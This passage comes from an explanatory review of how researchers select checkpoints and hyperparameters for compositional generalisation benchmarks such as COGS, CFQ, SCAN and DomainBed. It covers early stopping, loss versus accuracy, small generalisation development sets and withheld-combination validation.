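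Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *The Devil is in the Detail* that the stopping rule caused a large part of that result. The rule works if a network that no longer improves on familiar sentences has also stopped improving on unfamiliar ones. On COGS, any reasonable network soon reaches close to 100% accuracy on the validation set. Its validation loss then has little room to fall, and training ends after five checks without progress. Those checks take only 2,500 steps, or about 13 passes through the training data at 128 sentences per step.

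Csordás and colleagues instead trained for a fixed 50,000 steps, or about 265 passes through the training data, and tracked accuracy on the generalisation set throughout. They marked the checkpoint that the original rule would have picked. In some configurations, generalisation accuracy at that checkpoint was less than half its final value.

They then returned to Kim and Linzen's code and switched off early stopping, without their other improvements. Accuracy on the generalisation set rose from 35% to 65%. Their best model reached 81% with further changes, including a different scaling of the input vectors, a constant learning rate, and no label smoothing (a technique that trains a network to be slightly less than certain of its answers). Removing early stopping therefore accounts for about 30 of the 46 points gained.

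The original baseline was also sensitive to small changes in setup. When Csordás and colleagues changed its seed from 1 to 2, accuracy fell to 2.5%, and they report that even the type of graphics processor affected the result. The 2.5% score is more than five standard deviations below the mean that Kim and Linzen reported, which suggests that their five seeds understated the spread.

Early stopping may have widened this spread. If accuracy on new combinations is rising steeply when a run ends, stopping a few thousand steps earlier or later can change the result considerably. This would fit the long runs with the best input scaling, where the standard deviation between seeds rounded to zero. But long training doesn't always remove the spread, since five equally long runs with another scaling still had a standard deviation of 6 points.

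### Three scalings with the same validation score

A Transformer has no built-in sense of word order, so designers commonly add a vector for each word's position to the vector for the word itself. The relative and absolute sizes of these vectors at the start of training might seem a minor detail. Csordás and colleagues compared three schemes, in which d is the length of the vectors (512 on both datasets):

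- *Token embedding upscaling* multiplies the word vectors by √d and leaves the position vectors alone. Both original baselines used this scheme.
- *No scaling* draws the entries of the word vectors with a standard deviation of 1 and adds the position vectors as they are.
- *Position embedding downscaling* starts with smaller word vectors and divides the position vectors by √d.

Here are the results after 50,000 steps on COGS and 300,000 steps on PCFG's productivity split, as means over five runs with standard deviations.

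| Scaling | COGS validation | COGS generalisation | PCFG validation | PCFG generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding upscaling | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.07 | 0.47 ± 0.27 |
| No scaling | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.02 |
| Position embedding downscaling | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.80 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.65 ± 0.03 |

On COGS, the best and worst schemes have identical validation scores but differ by 18 points on new combinations. A developer who picked a scheme at random would get 73% on average.

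Validation accuracy is more useful on PCFG, where it isn't quite saturated. Token embedding upscaling was unstable and had the lowest validation and generalisation accuracy, so rejecting it based on validation accuracy would have been right. Of the other two schemes, no scaling had slightly higher validation accuracy and downscaling had slightly higher generalisation accuracy, but the differences are too small to mean much.

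Downscaling's good result on COGS may be related to the advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for small starting weights. By Csordás and colleagues' definitions, both kinds of vector start about 23 times smaller with downscaling than with no scaling, while their relative sizes stay the same. The link is uncertain because the two schemes hardly differed on PCFG.

The PCFG results are much weaker evidence for longer training than the COGS experiment, which changed only the stopping rule. Csordás and colleagues trained for about 237 epochs instead of 25, and report that this alone raised the Transformer's accuracy from 50% to 65% on the productivity split and from 72% to 87% on the systematicity split. But the runs that reached these figures also used downscaling. With the baseline's own scaling, the long runs averaged 47% and 75%, close to the original results. Since that scaling was unstable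 under the new training settings, we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra epochs contributed.

Different designs can also have the same validation accuracy but generalise differently. Csordás and colleagues trained four kinds of Transformer on a version of SCAN, a dataset for translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The training outputs had up to 26 actions. All four scored 100% on validation, but on longer outputs they scored 21%, 30%, 72% and 100%. The two better designs encode the distance between words instead of each word's absolute position, which makes it easier to predict when a long output should end.

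### When loss and accuracy rise together

A developer with some validation data from the compositional test distribution still has to decide what to measure on it. Kim and Linzen's rule used the loss, which for one answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Accuracy counts only whether the network's answer is right. On familiar data, loss usually falls as accuracy rises, and Csordás and colleagues confirmed this for the COGS validation set. However, they found that loss and accuracy both rose during training on the COGS generalisation set and on the first of CFQ's high-divergence splits.

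Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a developer tests two checkpoints of one run on the same ten examples.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4, each with loss 0.5 | 6, each with loss 0.1 |
| Wrong answers | 6, each with loss 2 | 4, each with loss 6 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Mean loss | 1.4 | 2.46 |

The later checkpoint gets more answers right and is more confident in them, but it is also much more confident in its mistakes. On the four examples it gets wrong, the probability of the correct answer has dropped from about 14% (a loss of 2) to 0.25% (a loss of 6). These examples contribute 24 of the total loss of 24.6, so a developer who selects by loss would keep the earlier checkpoint and lose 20 points of accuracy. Accuracy isn't affected by the network's confidence in its mistakes, because it counts every mistake equally.

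Csordás and colleagues tested this explanation on CFQ by dividing the test questions into those that the network answered correctly at some point in training and those that it never did. Losses in the first group fell and clustered near zero. Losses in the second group rose and spread out, reaching very high values for some questions, and this outweighed the improvement in the first group. They conclude that developers should select checkpoints by accuracy rather than loss, even when they have validation data for generalisation.

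On PCFG, the test loss fell, rose, and then fell again, a pattern known as *double descent*, while accuracy rose throughout. A patience rule applied to this loss could easily stop training during the rise and keep a checkpoint from around the first low point.

Language models that act as agents can behave similarly. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for 50 epochs on easy tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household. Validation loss reached its minimum within the first few epochs and then rose steadily, while success on both easy tasks and harder, unfamiliar ones could keep improving until much later. Selecting by loss therefore also risked discarding the best checkpoints here, although the harder tasks aren't necessarily new combinations of familiar parts.

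### What the two remedies can fix

These results support training for a long, fixed time and selecting checkpoints by accuracy instead of loss. The two remedies work better together than separately. If a developer kept the patience rule on COGS and only replaced validation loss with validation accuracy, training might end even sooner, because accuracy can't improve once it reaches 100% and the run would end five checks later.

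In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy can also be a worse stopping signal than loss on ordinary data. They trained classifiers on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, and compared each selected checkpoint with the best one in the full run. When training ran to the end, choosing a checkpoint by the target measure, such as accuracy, often worked as well as or better than choosing by loss. The target measure could do worse than loss if it also decided when to stop training. No criterion was best in every setting. These experiments didn't involve compositional test splits, but they support separating the decision to stop from the choice of checkpoint.

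A developer who trains for a long fixed budget still has to decide how many steps are enough, and in-distribution validation gives little help once it has saturated. Csordás and colleagues used the generalisation set to see that training for 50,000 steps improved results on COGS, and they say they had no choice but to do so. They also used test results to pick the best scaling for each dataset. This is a reasonable way to show what a design can do, but their best figures partly reflect oracle selection.

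Keeping the last checkpoint can also fail badly. Some of their Transformers suddenly dropped to 0% accuracy late in training and never recovered, and the Llama agents' accuracy dropped sharply at some late checkpoints. In-distribution validation can at least detect a complete collapse. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, the standard Transformer's validation accuracy was 0.80 ± 0.45 over five runs, which is what four perfect runs and one at zero would give.

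Neither remedy helps a developer choose between finished runs with equal validation scores. After 50,000 steps, the unscaled Transformers on COGS all had validation accuracy that rounded to 1.00, but their accuracy on new combinations had a standard deviation of 6 points. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best of five runs is expected to be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing at random leaves an expected selection gap of about 7 points. One of the better Transformer designs on SCAN also had perfect validation scores, but its standard deviation on new combinations was 21 points, which gives an expected gap of about 24 points.

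For this reason, Csordás and colleagues call for datasets with separate validation and test sets for generalisation, alongside the usual in-distribution ones. COGS, PCFG and SCAN had no such validation set. CFQ had one, but its creators argued that developers should tune models only on in-distribution data.

Csordás and colleagues suggest making the generalisation test set harder than the validation set. Developers could then measure progress on the validation set, and a model tuned too closely to it would do badly on the test. This is easy for productivity, where the test can use longer sequences. For other kinds of generalisation, they propose using several datasets that pose the same problem, some for development and others for testing.

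### COGS results in 2025 and 2026

Much larger models have improved only slightly on the 2021 results. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two general-purpose language models from 2024 on COGS. Llama-3.1-8B reached 81.1% and Qwen-2.5-7B reached 82.1%. Further training that rewarded completely correct answers raised these scores to 83.9% and 83.2%. Both models have hundreds of times as many parameters as the Transformer that scored 81% in 2021, which had about 10 million and no pretraining.

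The scores may be so close because 18 of the test's 21 cases are lexical. A model that solved all of these and failed every structural case would score 86%. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) reports nearly this result for a network that Lake and Baroni trained by meta-learning in 2023, which scored above 99% on the lexical cases and 0% on the structural ones. The same paper argues that Transformers can solve the structural cases but have difficulty learning to do so. Its evidence comes from RASP, a programming language designed to describe computations that a Transformer can perform.

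The original baseline scored zero or nearly zero on every structural case. If the structural cases also stayed at zero in the 2021 experiments, the average on lexical cases would have risen from about 41% in the original baseline to about 94% in the best model. Longer training would then have fixed most of the lexical errors without improving performance on the structural cases. We can't confirm this from overall scores.

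Some of these failures persist on SLOG, which adds 17 structural categories to COGS. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) tested a small network that learns grammatical rules from the training sentences. The network averaged 67.3% over ten seeds. In results from 2023, AM-Parser, a system with hand-written rules, scored 70.8%, and two pretrained language models, T5 and LLaMA, scored about 40%. However, all ten of Wei's runs scored 0% on subjects with a phrase like "on the table".

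Researchers disagree about whether that case is a fair test. Some consider the problem badly posed because the training data contain such phrases only in objects, which is compatible with a language in which subjects can't take them. Kim and Linzen reply that children probably don't hear modifiers in every possible position either, and still learn a rule that covers all of them.

The variety of the training data also affects generalisation. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, created versions of COGS with more ways of building a noun phrase, such as adding adjectives. This improved accuracy on modified subjects, and they argue that earlier Transformers failed mainly because the original sentences had too little structural variety.

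*ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of how COGS logical forms are written that strongly affect accuracy. A network can therefore interpret a sentence correctly and still be marked wrong because of notation, so a developer who selects models by exact-match accuracy on COGS is partly selecting for mastery of that notation.

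## Choosing with a sample of the generalisation set: COGS and CFQ

When in-distribution validation can't distinguish networks that generalise compositionally from those that don't, a developer can instead validate on a small sample from the compositional test distribution. The developer keeps this sample, called a *generalisation development set*, out of training and picks the network with the highest accuracy on it. But small samples give noisy scores, and some researchers argue that choosing a network this way defeats the purpose of the test.

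### The Gen Dev protocol

Conklin and colleagues used a generalisation development set in their 2021 work on COGS. In preliminary experiments, almost all their networks scored above 99% on the ordinary validation set, while accuracy on the generalisation set ranged from 10% to 70%. They therefore found it extremely difficult to select a model or to make the selection reproducible. They suspect this also contributed to the large variation in earlier published results.

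They had settings to choose because they were testing a new training method, a form of meta-learning. At each step, the algorithm draws one batch of training sentences at random and a second batch of sentences similar to the first. It makes a trial update to the weights θ using the first batch, with step size α, and then changes the original weights to reduce the sum of two losses:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_1(\theta), \qquad L = L_1(\theta) + L_2(\theta').$$

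Here $L_1$ is the loss on the first batch and $L_2(\theta')$ is the loss on the second batch after the trial update. Memorising a long phrase from the first batch lowers $L_1$ but does little to lower $L_2$, because the second batch has many of the same words in different arrangements. The developer has to set α and a "temperature" that controls how strongly the algorithm favours the most similar sentences for the second batch.

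Conklin and colleagues chose these two settings and tested the result in three steps:

1. They sampled a small subset of the COGS generalisation set, which they call Gen Dev, and compared settings by accuracy on it.
2. They retrained from scratch with the chosen settings, using random seeds that had played no part in the tuning.
3. They trained every network for 6,000 steps and tested its last checkpoint.

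No network trained on Gen Dev, since its combinations would then no longer have been new. A setting can score best on Gen Dev through one or two lucky runs, and retraining with fresh seeds removes that luck from the final result. Training for a fixed number of steps avoids the early stopping problem on COGS and keeps generalisation results out of the choice of checkpoint.

Here are their Transformers' mean accuracies in per cent, over ten runs for each training method. The meta-learning methods differ in how they pick the second batch.

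| Training method | Ordinary test | Gen Dev | Full generalisation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.5 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| Meta-learning, random sentences | 99.6 | 60.9 | 64.4 |
| Meta-learning, shared word sequences | 99.6 | 62.3 | 64.8 |
| Meta-learning, fewest word changes | 99.7 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Meta-learning, shared grammatical structure | 99.6 | 64.1 | 66.7 |

The five methods rank in the same order by accuracy on Gen Dev as by accuracy on the full set. The same is true of their LSTMs, except for a tie on the full set. The ordinary test scores differ by at most 0.2 points, and the best method ties with two others. Gen Dev scores are two to four points lower than scores on the full set, perhaps because the sample happened to contain harder sentences, but the drop affects all five methods and so hardly changes the comparison.

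The order of the three middle methods is probably due to chance, though. They are only half a point apart on the full set, and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 4 to 6 points, so a mean over ten runs is uncertain by one to two points.

### Why they didn't tune the seed

Conklin and colleagues did not select seeds by their Gen Dev performance, because differences between seeds were as large as the improvements they wanted to measure. With the version of their method that looks for the fewest word changes, ten Transformers that differed only in seed scored between 54% and 73% on COGS.

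The table shows how much seed tuning could distort a comparison between methods. With standard training, the Transformers averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points between runs. The best of ten runs should reach about 64.3%, which is almost the average for the meta-learning method with the 19-point range. A researcher who reported the best seed for one method and the average for the other could therefore make the difference almost disappear, or roughly double it.

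Conklin and colleagues also found that some seeds did consistently better than others across conditions. If so, two methods tested on different seeds could differ only because one was tested on better seeds, so they recommend using the same seeds for every method. Their example of 54% and 73% comes from a single method, so it shows how much results can vary between seeds, but not whether the same seeds do better across conditions.

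This doesn't necessarily conflict with the lookup-table reruns, which kept the initialisation but changed the data order. Each of Conklin and colleagues' seeds fixed both, and a particular combination of initialisation and data order might work well under several similar training methods even if neither helps on its own.

The objection to seed tuning concerns fair comparisons between methods. A developer who just needs one good network can use Gen Dev to choose between finished runs, as long as they keep the winning network itself and don't retrain it from its seed. Choosing the best of the ten networks above would gain 8 points over a random choice, which would get about 65% on average.

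### How far a small sample can be trusted

Suppose ten runs all have a true accuracy of 60% on new combinations, and a developer scores each on 100 sentences. Each score has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}.$$

The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring candidate should therefore score about 67.5% on average, 7.5 points above its true accuracy, even though it is no better than the other nine. This bias grows with more candidates and shrinks with a larger sample.

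| Sentences in the sample | Expected bias, best of 10 runs | Expected bias, best of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 points | 12.3 points |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 3.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |

These figures assume that the runs make independent errors. But all runs are tested on the same sentences, and if they tend to fail on the same ones, their scores are correlated and the bias is smaller.

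Testing the winner on fresh sentences removes the bias, because those sentences were not used to choose it. Its expected score on them is 60%. The developer therefore needs two samples of new combinations, one for choosing a model and one for reporting its score.

A developer can choose a good run even when its score on the selection sample is inflated. In Conklin and colleagues' example, true accuracies average 65% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If they are roughly normally distributed, oracle selection among ten runs would find one about 9.7 points above the average. Selection on 100 sentences would find one about 7.7 points above it, which is about 80% of the oracle's gain and leaves a selection gap of 2 points. The chosen run's score on those sentences would overstate its true accuracy by more than 4 points. With 1,000 sentences, the selection gap would fall to about 0.3 points.

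Choosing hyperparameter settings is harder than choosing among finished runs, because the developer has to predict how a setting will perform with other seeds. *Compositional Generalisation with Structured Reordering and Fertility Layers* (2022) reports that accuracy often varies so much between initialisations that tuning is difficult even with a compositional development set. Each of its hyperparameter searches covered 20 random configurations, and the main experiments then used new seeds.

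If 20 configurations are equally good and the developer trains each once, a standard deviation of 6 points between seeds makes the highest-scoring one look about 11 points better than it is. A larger development set can't reduce this error, since it comes from the training runs, not the sentences. Training each configuration five times would reduce it to about 5 points but would take 100 runs. Retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds gives an unbiased score for it, but can't recover a better one that the developer rejected because of an unlucky run.

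Choosing a model by its test accuracy does less harm on in-distribution data than textbooks suggest. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 networks on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks. In each search they trained 30 networks with different settings and seeds, picked one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared the test accuracy of the two picks. The difference is the selection gap of validation on in-distribution data.

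The gap was zero in 41% of searches on one image benchmark and 48% on the other, nearly always because both criteria selected the same network. Two unrelated criteria choosing among 30 networks would select the same one about 3% of the time. On MRPC, a test of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the gap was zero in 13% of searches. Average gaps on the image benchmarks were around half the normal variation between repeated searches. The ranking of architectures barely changed when Fregonara and colleagues tuned all of them on the test set.

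These reassuring results depend on validation and test data coming from the same distribution. In that case, ordinary validation already finds good networks, so looking at the test set adds little. On COGS, ordinary validation provides almost no guidance, so looking at the test set helps a great deal. This is why Gen Dev is used, but it also makes comparisons more unfair when one method is tuned on a sample of the generalisation set and another only on in-distribution data.

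### The objection from the CFQ authors

CFQ comes with validation sets drawn from the same distributions as its high-divergence test sets, so a developer could use them just like Gen Dev. Keysers and colleagues advise against this when the aim is to measure how well a *model* generalises to an *unknown* test distribution, as opposed to how well an *architecture* can do on a *known* one. For the first aim, they recommend tuning on a random split of the data or a random part of the training set.

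Keysers and colleagues argue that tuning on validation data from the test distribution adapts the settings to one particular difference between training and test compounds. A high score then shows that the architecture can produce networks that generalise in this one way, given suitable settings, but not that the same settings would work for other new combinations. Choosing the settings this way is enough to cause what they call "leaking information about the test set", even if no network is given a test sentence.

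For example, suppose a developer tries 50 configurations and keeps the one that does best on sentences longer than those in training. It may do best because of how it encodes word positions, which helps with length but not with familiar words in new roles. Its score on long sentences would then be a poor estimate of how well it handles an unexpected kind of novelty.

Following their own advice, Keysers and colleagues tuned three architectures on a random CFQ split and used the same settings, including the number of training steps, for all their experiments on CFQ and SCAN.

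Csordás and colleagues reply that this leaves developers without guidance, because in-distribution accuracy on these datasets is already at or near 100%. Testing new ideas requires a measure that shows gradual improvement, and developing on the test set risks overfitting to it. They therefore call for separate generalisation validation sets.

Results on SCAN suggest that compositional generalisation can depend heavily on settings that in-distribution validation can't distinguish. Keysers and colleagues' LSTM scored 99.9% on a random split of SCAN but averaged 6.1% on three high-divergence splits. On the same kind of splits, Conklin and colleagues' LSTM with standard training scored 27.4%, 31.0% and 9.6%, an average of 22.7%. Conklin and colleagues think the difference is probably due to their choice of settings. However, they took most of those settings from related work without tuning them,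 so the result isn't evidence that a generalisation development set would have found them.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. Keysers and colleagues' rule suits a researcher who wants to know how a system will cope with combinations that nobody anticipated. A developer who knows what kinds of new combinations the network will meet, and can collect some examples, has no good reason to ignore them, even though leaking the same information would spoil a benchmark.

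Many developers know roughly what kind of novelty to expect but have no sample of it. They can hold out some combinations from the training data for validation, but success on these may not carry over to others. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports a small comparison in which validating on one held-out combination usually led to worse choices than ordinary validation.

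Another compromise is to limit how much the developer can adapt to each test. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) tests a method for preventing networks from relying on superficial patterns in their training data. The paper uses development sets from the test distributions and acknowledges that this isn't ideal. To partly compensate, it uses one value of the method's main setting for every task. It argues that a value that works on such varied tasks should also work where no such development set exists. A rival method had no setting that worked on every task, so the paper uses the best setting for each task. This favours the rival, which makes any advantage of the new method more convincing.

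A fresh test set corrects the selected network's inflated score, but it doesn't resolve the objection in the CFQ paper, because it contains the same kinds of novelty as the sample used for selection. In the COGS generalisation set, 18 of the 21 kinds of novelty are new combinations of familiar words and familiar structures. If both samples come from this set, a network could be selected and pass the fresh test mainly by handling these combinations, and then fail for users who produce deeply nested sentences.

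The overall score can also hide differences between candidates. Two of Conklin and colleagues' meta-learning methods had nearly equal overall accuracy on COGS but clearly different accuracy on some kinds of generalisation. A random sample of 100 COGS sentences has only about five of each kind, which is too few to detect most such differences. A developer who expects one kind to matter more in use should include more examples of it in the sample.

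### Ordinary, compositional and combined validation sets

Tiffany Duneau directly compared several validation sets in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*. The task came from bAbI, a collection of simple reading tests. Each story describes people moving between rooms, as in "Bill travelled to the kitchen", and ends with a yes-or-no question such as "Is Bill in the kitchen?" The test stories were longer than the training stories, so the task tested productivity.

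The models in this comparison were small quantum circuits simulated on conventional computers. Each word had its own trainable component, and the story's grammar determined how the components connected. Duneau split the data into five folds, saved the model after every pass through the training data, and checked which saved model she would have selected using each validation set.

| Validation set | Stories it contains |
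|---|---|
| V (ordinary) | Same distribution as training |
| A | Mostly the harder stories from V |
| C (compositional) | Same distribution as the test |
| B | The stories from C that are practical to evaluate |
| AB (combined) | A and B together |
| All (combined) | V and C together |

With a combined set, a developer can select a model by overall accuracy or by an estimate of Duneau's compositionality score, which rises with training accuracy and falls as the gap between training and test accuracy widens. The estimate uses the two halves of the combined set in place of the training and test sets.

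The best available model, or one very close to it, was reliably among the top 4% by accuracy on the ordinary validation set V. But so many other models had similar accuracy that accuracy on V was not enough to identify the best one.

Estimated compositionality scores narrowed the choice to fewer models, but they were noisy. Selecting by these scores found good models in three of the five folds, sometimes the best available. Duneau suggests the validation sets may have been too small, since each fold set aside only 20% of the stories of each length. Overfitting also caused errors, because high accuracy on the training set lowered a model's true score without affecting the estimate.

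Selecting by the estimated score gave similar results to selecting by overall accuracy on the same data, but it tended to favour models with a smaller drop in accuracy between training and test. In three of the five folds, a high compositionality score came with lower test accuracy. For example, a model that gets 82% on short stories and 77% on long ones has a much smaller drop than one that gets 95% and 78%, but the second is better on both. If a developer mainly wants correct answers on new combinations, accuracy on C or B is a better criterion than the size of the drop.

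Duneau recommends AB with the compositionality score, partly because it needs fewer evaluations than the full combined set. She used it to select the models for her main experiments, which also included conventional neural networks. On longer stories, and on a separate test with synonyms, the selected models scored about 90 to 97% on training data and 70 to 80% on test data. These figures don't measure how much AB helped, because the same criterion selected all the models.

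The comparison of validation sets covers only one task and one type of small model, and the differences between folds were large. Even so, noise is likely to be a problem for any developer with a small sample of new combinations. Duneau proposes shortlisting models by their estimated compositionality scores, then choosing between them with a second compositional validation set. To report an unbiased result, a developer would need a third sample for the final test.

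## Holding out combinations from the training data: 3,600 vision networks

A developer who has no examples from the compositional test distribution can withhold some combinations from the training data, train on the rest and validate on the withheld ones, as with the folds of unseen pairs for the lookup tables. Unlike the Gen Dev protocol, this method uses no test examples, so it can't leak information about the test. But it works only if networks that do well on the withheld combinations also do well on other new combinations. In an experiment with more than 3,600 image classifiers, validating on a withheld combination selected slightly worse checkpoints than ordinary validation did.

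### Selection rules in domain generalisation

Researchers in *domain generalisation* face a similar problem. They train a network on data from several sources, called domains, and test it on a domain missing from training. For example, a network might learn to recognise animals in photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then be tested on sketches.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for this problem is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing the model. They built DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine baseline algorithms and three selection rules:

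- *Training-domain validation* is ordinary in-distribution validation, using data set aside from every training domain.
- *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* holds out whole domains. For each candidate group of settings, the developer trains one network per training domain, each time leaving out a different domain and scoring the network on it. The developer then picks the settings with the best average score and trains a final network on all the training domains.
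- *Test-domain validation* is a form of oracle selection. The developer picks the model with the highest accuracy on validation data from the test domain.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation is the closest of these to withholding combinations, but it has two drawbacks. With three training domains, each network learns from only two, and the best settings for two domains may not be the best for three. It also discards the networks it scores, as cross-validation over initialisations does, so it can't be used to choose between runs that differ only in their seed.

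Even the oracle rule needs limits to be informative. WOODS, a benchmark suite that bases its selection rules on DomainBed, allows only one evaluation on the test-domain validation data for each group of settings, at the last checkpoint, so developers can't also use those data for early stopping. Test results can also leak into model selection without the oracle rule. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, points out that researchers can follow DomainBed's procedure and still benefit from test results if they used them earlier to choose the range of settings to search.

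Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented standard training matched the state of the art on all their datasets, so some of the apparent advantage of specialised methods may have come from how researchers tuned and selected their models.

*Ensemble of Averages* (2021) proposes averaging a network's weights over many steps of a training run and evaluating the averaged network. This raised the rank correlation between in-domain validation accuracy and test-domain accuracy, so the checkpoint with the best validation score was more likely to be a good choice. Averaging may help by removing some of the random movement between neighbouring checkpoints. It would be less useful on the compositional tasks in which every late checkpoint scores 100% on validation.

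The main argument for ordinary validation is that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data too. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) shows that this trend can depend on pooling all the unfamiliar data. In chest X-ray diagnosis, models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest). The paper introduces a procedure that searches for subsets where the trend reverses, and gives examples from DomainBed's datasets. Since the procedure looks for reversals, we can't infer from these examples how common reversals are. But a developer whose users' cases come mostly from such a subset would do better to pick a model with lower validation accuracy.

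### Grids of attributes in five image datasets

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, researchers at IBM Research and ETH Zurich compared ordinary validation with validation on a withheld combination. For each pair of attributes, such as an object's shape and size, they trained separate networks to name both attributes from a picture.

| Dataset | Pictures | Attributes | Pairs |
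|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | Computer models of cars | Type, orientation, elevation | 3 |
| dSprites | Flat black-and-white shapes | Shape, size | 1 |
| I-RAVEN | Shapes from visual puzzles | Shape, size, colour | 3 |
| MPI3D | Photographs of objects on a robot arm | Shape, size, colour, height, background | 10 |
| Shapes3D | Solid objects in a simple room | Shape, size, colours of object, wall and floor | 10 |

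Each pair of attributes forms a grid, like the one of colours and shapes in the first section. The researchers held out about 10% of the combinations in each grid for testing. On Shapes3D, for example, the floor and wall can each have ten colours, so about ten of the 100 combinations go into the test. On dSprites, three shapes and six sizes make 18 combinations, and about two go into the test. The researchers withheld one more combination for compositional validation and set aside 10% of the training pictures for ordinary validation.

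They report results for 19 network designs, with five seeds for each design and pair. Most of the designs are standard image classifiers, including ResNets and vision transformers, and a few started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. One design, called *explicitly disentangled*, uses a separate network for each attribute. In all, they trained more than 3,600 networks.

On every dataset except Cars3D, most designs averaged 99.9% or more on ordinary validation. Their averages on the test combinations ranged from 0 to 100%.

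### Three criteria for choosing a checkpoint

The researchers compared three selection criteria. The first two are accuracy on the ordinary validation set, $\mathrm{val}_{\mathrm{ID}}$, and accuracy on the withheld combination, $\mathrm{val}_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ (ID stands for in-distribution and OOD for out-of-distribution). The third is a weighted mix of the two:

$$\mathrm{val}_{\mathrm{WIO}} = \mathrm{val}_{\mathrm{ID}} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,(\mathrm{val}_{\mathrm{OOD}} - 100).$$

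The paper sets λ = 10, so ten points of accuracy on the withheld combination count as much as one point on the ordinary validation set. Subtracting 100 lowers every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which model is selected.

They used each criterion to pick a checkpoint from every run, then compared that checkpoint's test accuracy with the highest the run reached. This selection gap averaged 9.26 points for ordinary validation and 9.97 points for the withheld combination.

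The gap for the weighted criterion is unclear. The paper's text gives it as 0.71 points more than the gap for ordinary validation, which would make it 9.97 points, the same as for the withheld combination. But the same passage ranks the weighted criterion second and the withheld combination last. Either the two gaps differ by too little to show after rounding, or the 0.71 points is the increase for the withheld combination. The weighted criterion's gap is therefore probably between 9.26 and 9.97 points.

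The difference of 0.71 points is small compared with the average gap to the best checkpoint, which was nine or ten points for every criterion. The researchers conclude that a better criterion could still bring large gains.

Some of that gap probably can't be closed, though, because the oracle picks the peak of a fluctuating test accuracy. Suppose a run's test accuracy has levelled off and varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of 100 independent checkpoints would then be about 10 points above the average. The real effect would be smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. If the fluctuations are specific to the test combinations, no other data can predict them.

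The averages also depend on the mix of tasks, and MPI3D and Shapes3D dominate because they supply 20 of the 27 pairs. Runs that never learned to handle new combinations pull all the averages down, because their gap is near zero under any criterion.

### Why the withheld combination did worse

A single combination gives very little information, even if the developer has many pictures of it. A network that recognises a small heart in one position will often recognise it in others, so its errors on one combination tend to occur together. In the extreme case, it gets every picture of the combination right or every picture wrong.

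Suppose checkpoint A handles 70% of new combinations and checkpoint B handles 50%, independently of each other. With one withheld combination, only A gets it right 35% of the time, only B does 15% of the time, and they tie the other 50%. With ten withheld combinations, A would beat B 76% of the time and lose 12%. But withholding ten combinations leaves less variety in the training data, which can make every checkpoint worse.

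A withheld combination can also be much easier or harder than the test combinations. On I-RAVEN, the smallest ResNet averaged 79% on the withheld combinations and 38% on the test combinations, while on MPI3D the same design averaged 31% and 46%. A combination that is too easy or too hard gives many checkpoints the same score.

The researchers also observe that networks that do well on new combinations are usually underfitted, meaning they haven't yet learned the familiar combinations well. They chose λ = 10 to avoid selecting such networks. Suppose an early checkpoint scores 90% on ordinary validation and 80% on the withheld combination, while a later one scores 100% and 60%. Validation on the withheld combination alone would select the early checkpoint. The weighted criterion would select the later one, because the weighted scores are 90 − 2 = 88 and 100 − 4 = 96.

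Once ordinary validation accuracy reaches 100%, the weighted criterion ranks the remaining checkpoints only by accuracy on the withheld combination. It therefore excludes underfitted checkpoints but is still affected by the noise of relying on one combination. The figure for its gap is unclear, which leaves two explanations open. If the gap is 9.97 points, excluding underfitted checkpoints did not help, and the weakness lies in the withheld combination itself. If it is close to 9.26 points, underfitting explains most of the difference.

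Longer training did not solve the problem here, unlike on COGS. The researchers trained one large ResNet for up to 240 times as many steps on selected pairs from three of the datasets, with two seeds and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights). On Cars3D, this meant 60,000 passes through the data instead of 250. Training accuracy always reached 100%, but performance on new combinations at best levelled off below a perfect score. In the worst cases, performance fell even on the ordinary validation set.

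### Choosing between designs and between runs

The comparison above covers only choosing a checkpoint within a run. The average gaps of 9.26 and 9.97 points are little help to a developer choosing between several finished networks that all score 100% on ordinary validation. The paper's results for each design offer some indirect evidence on that choice.

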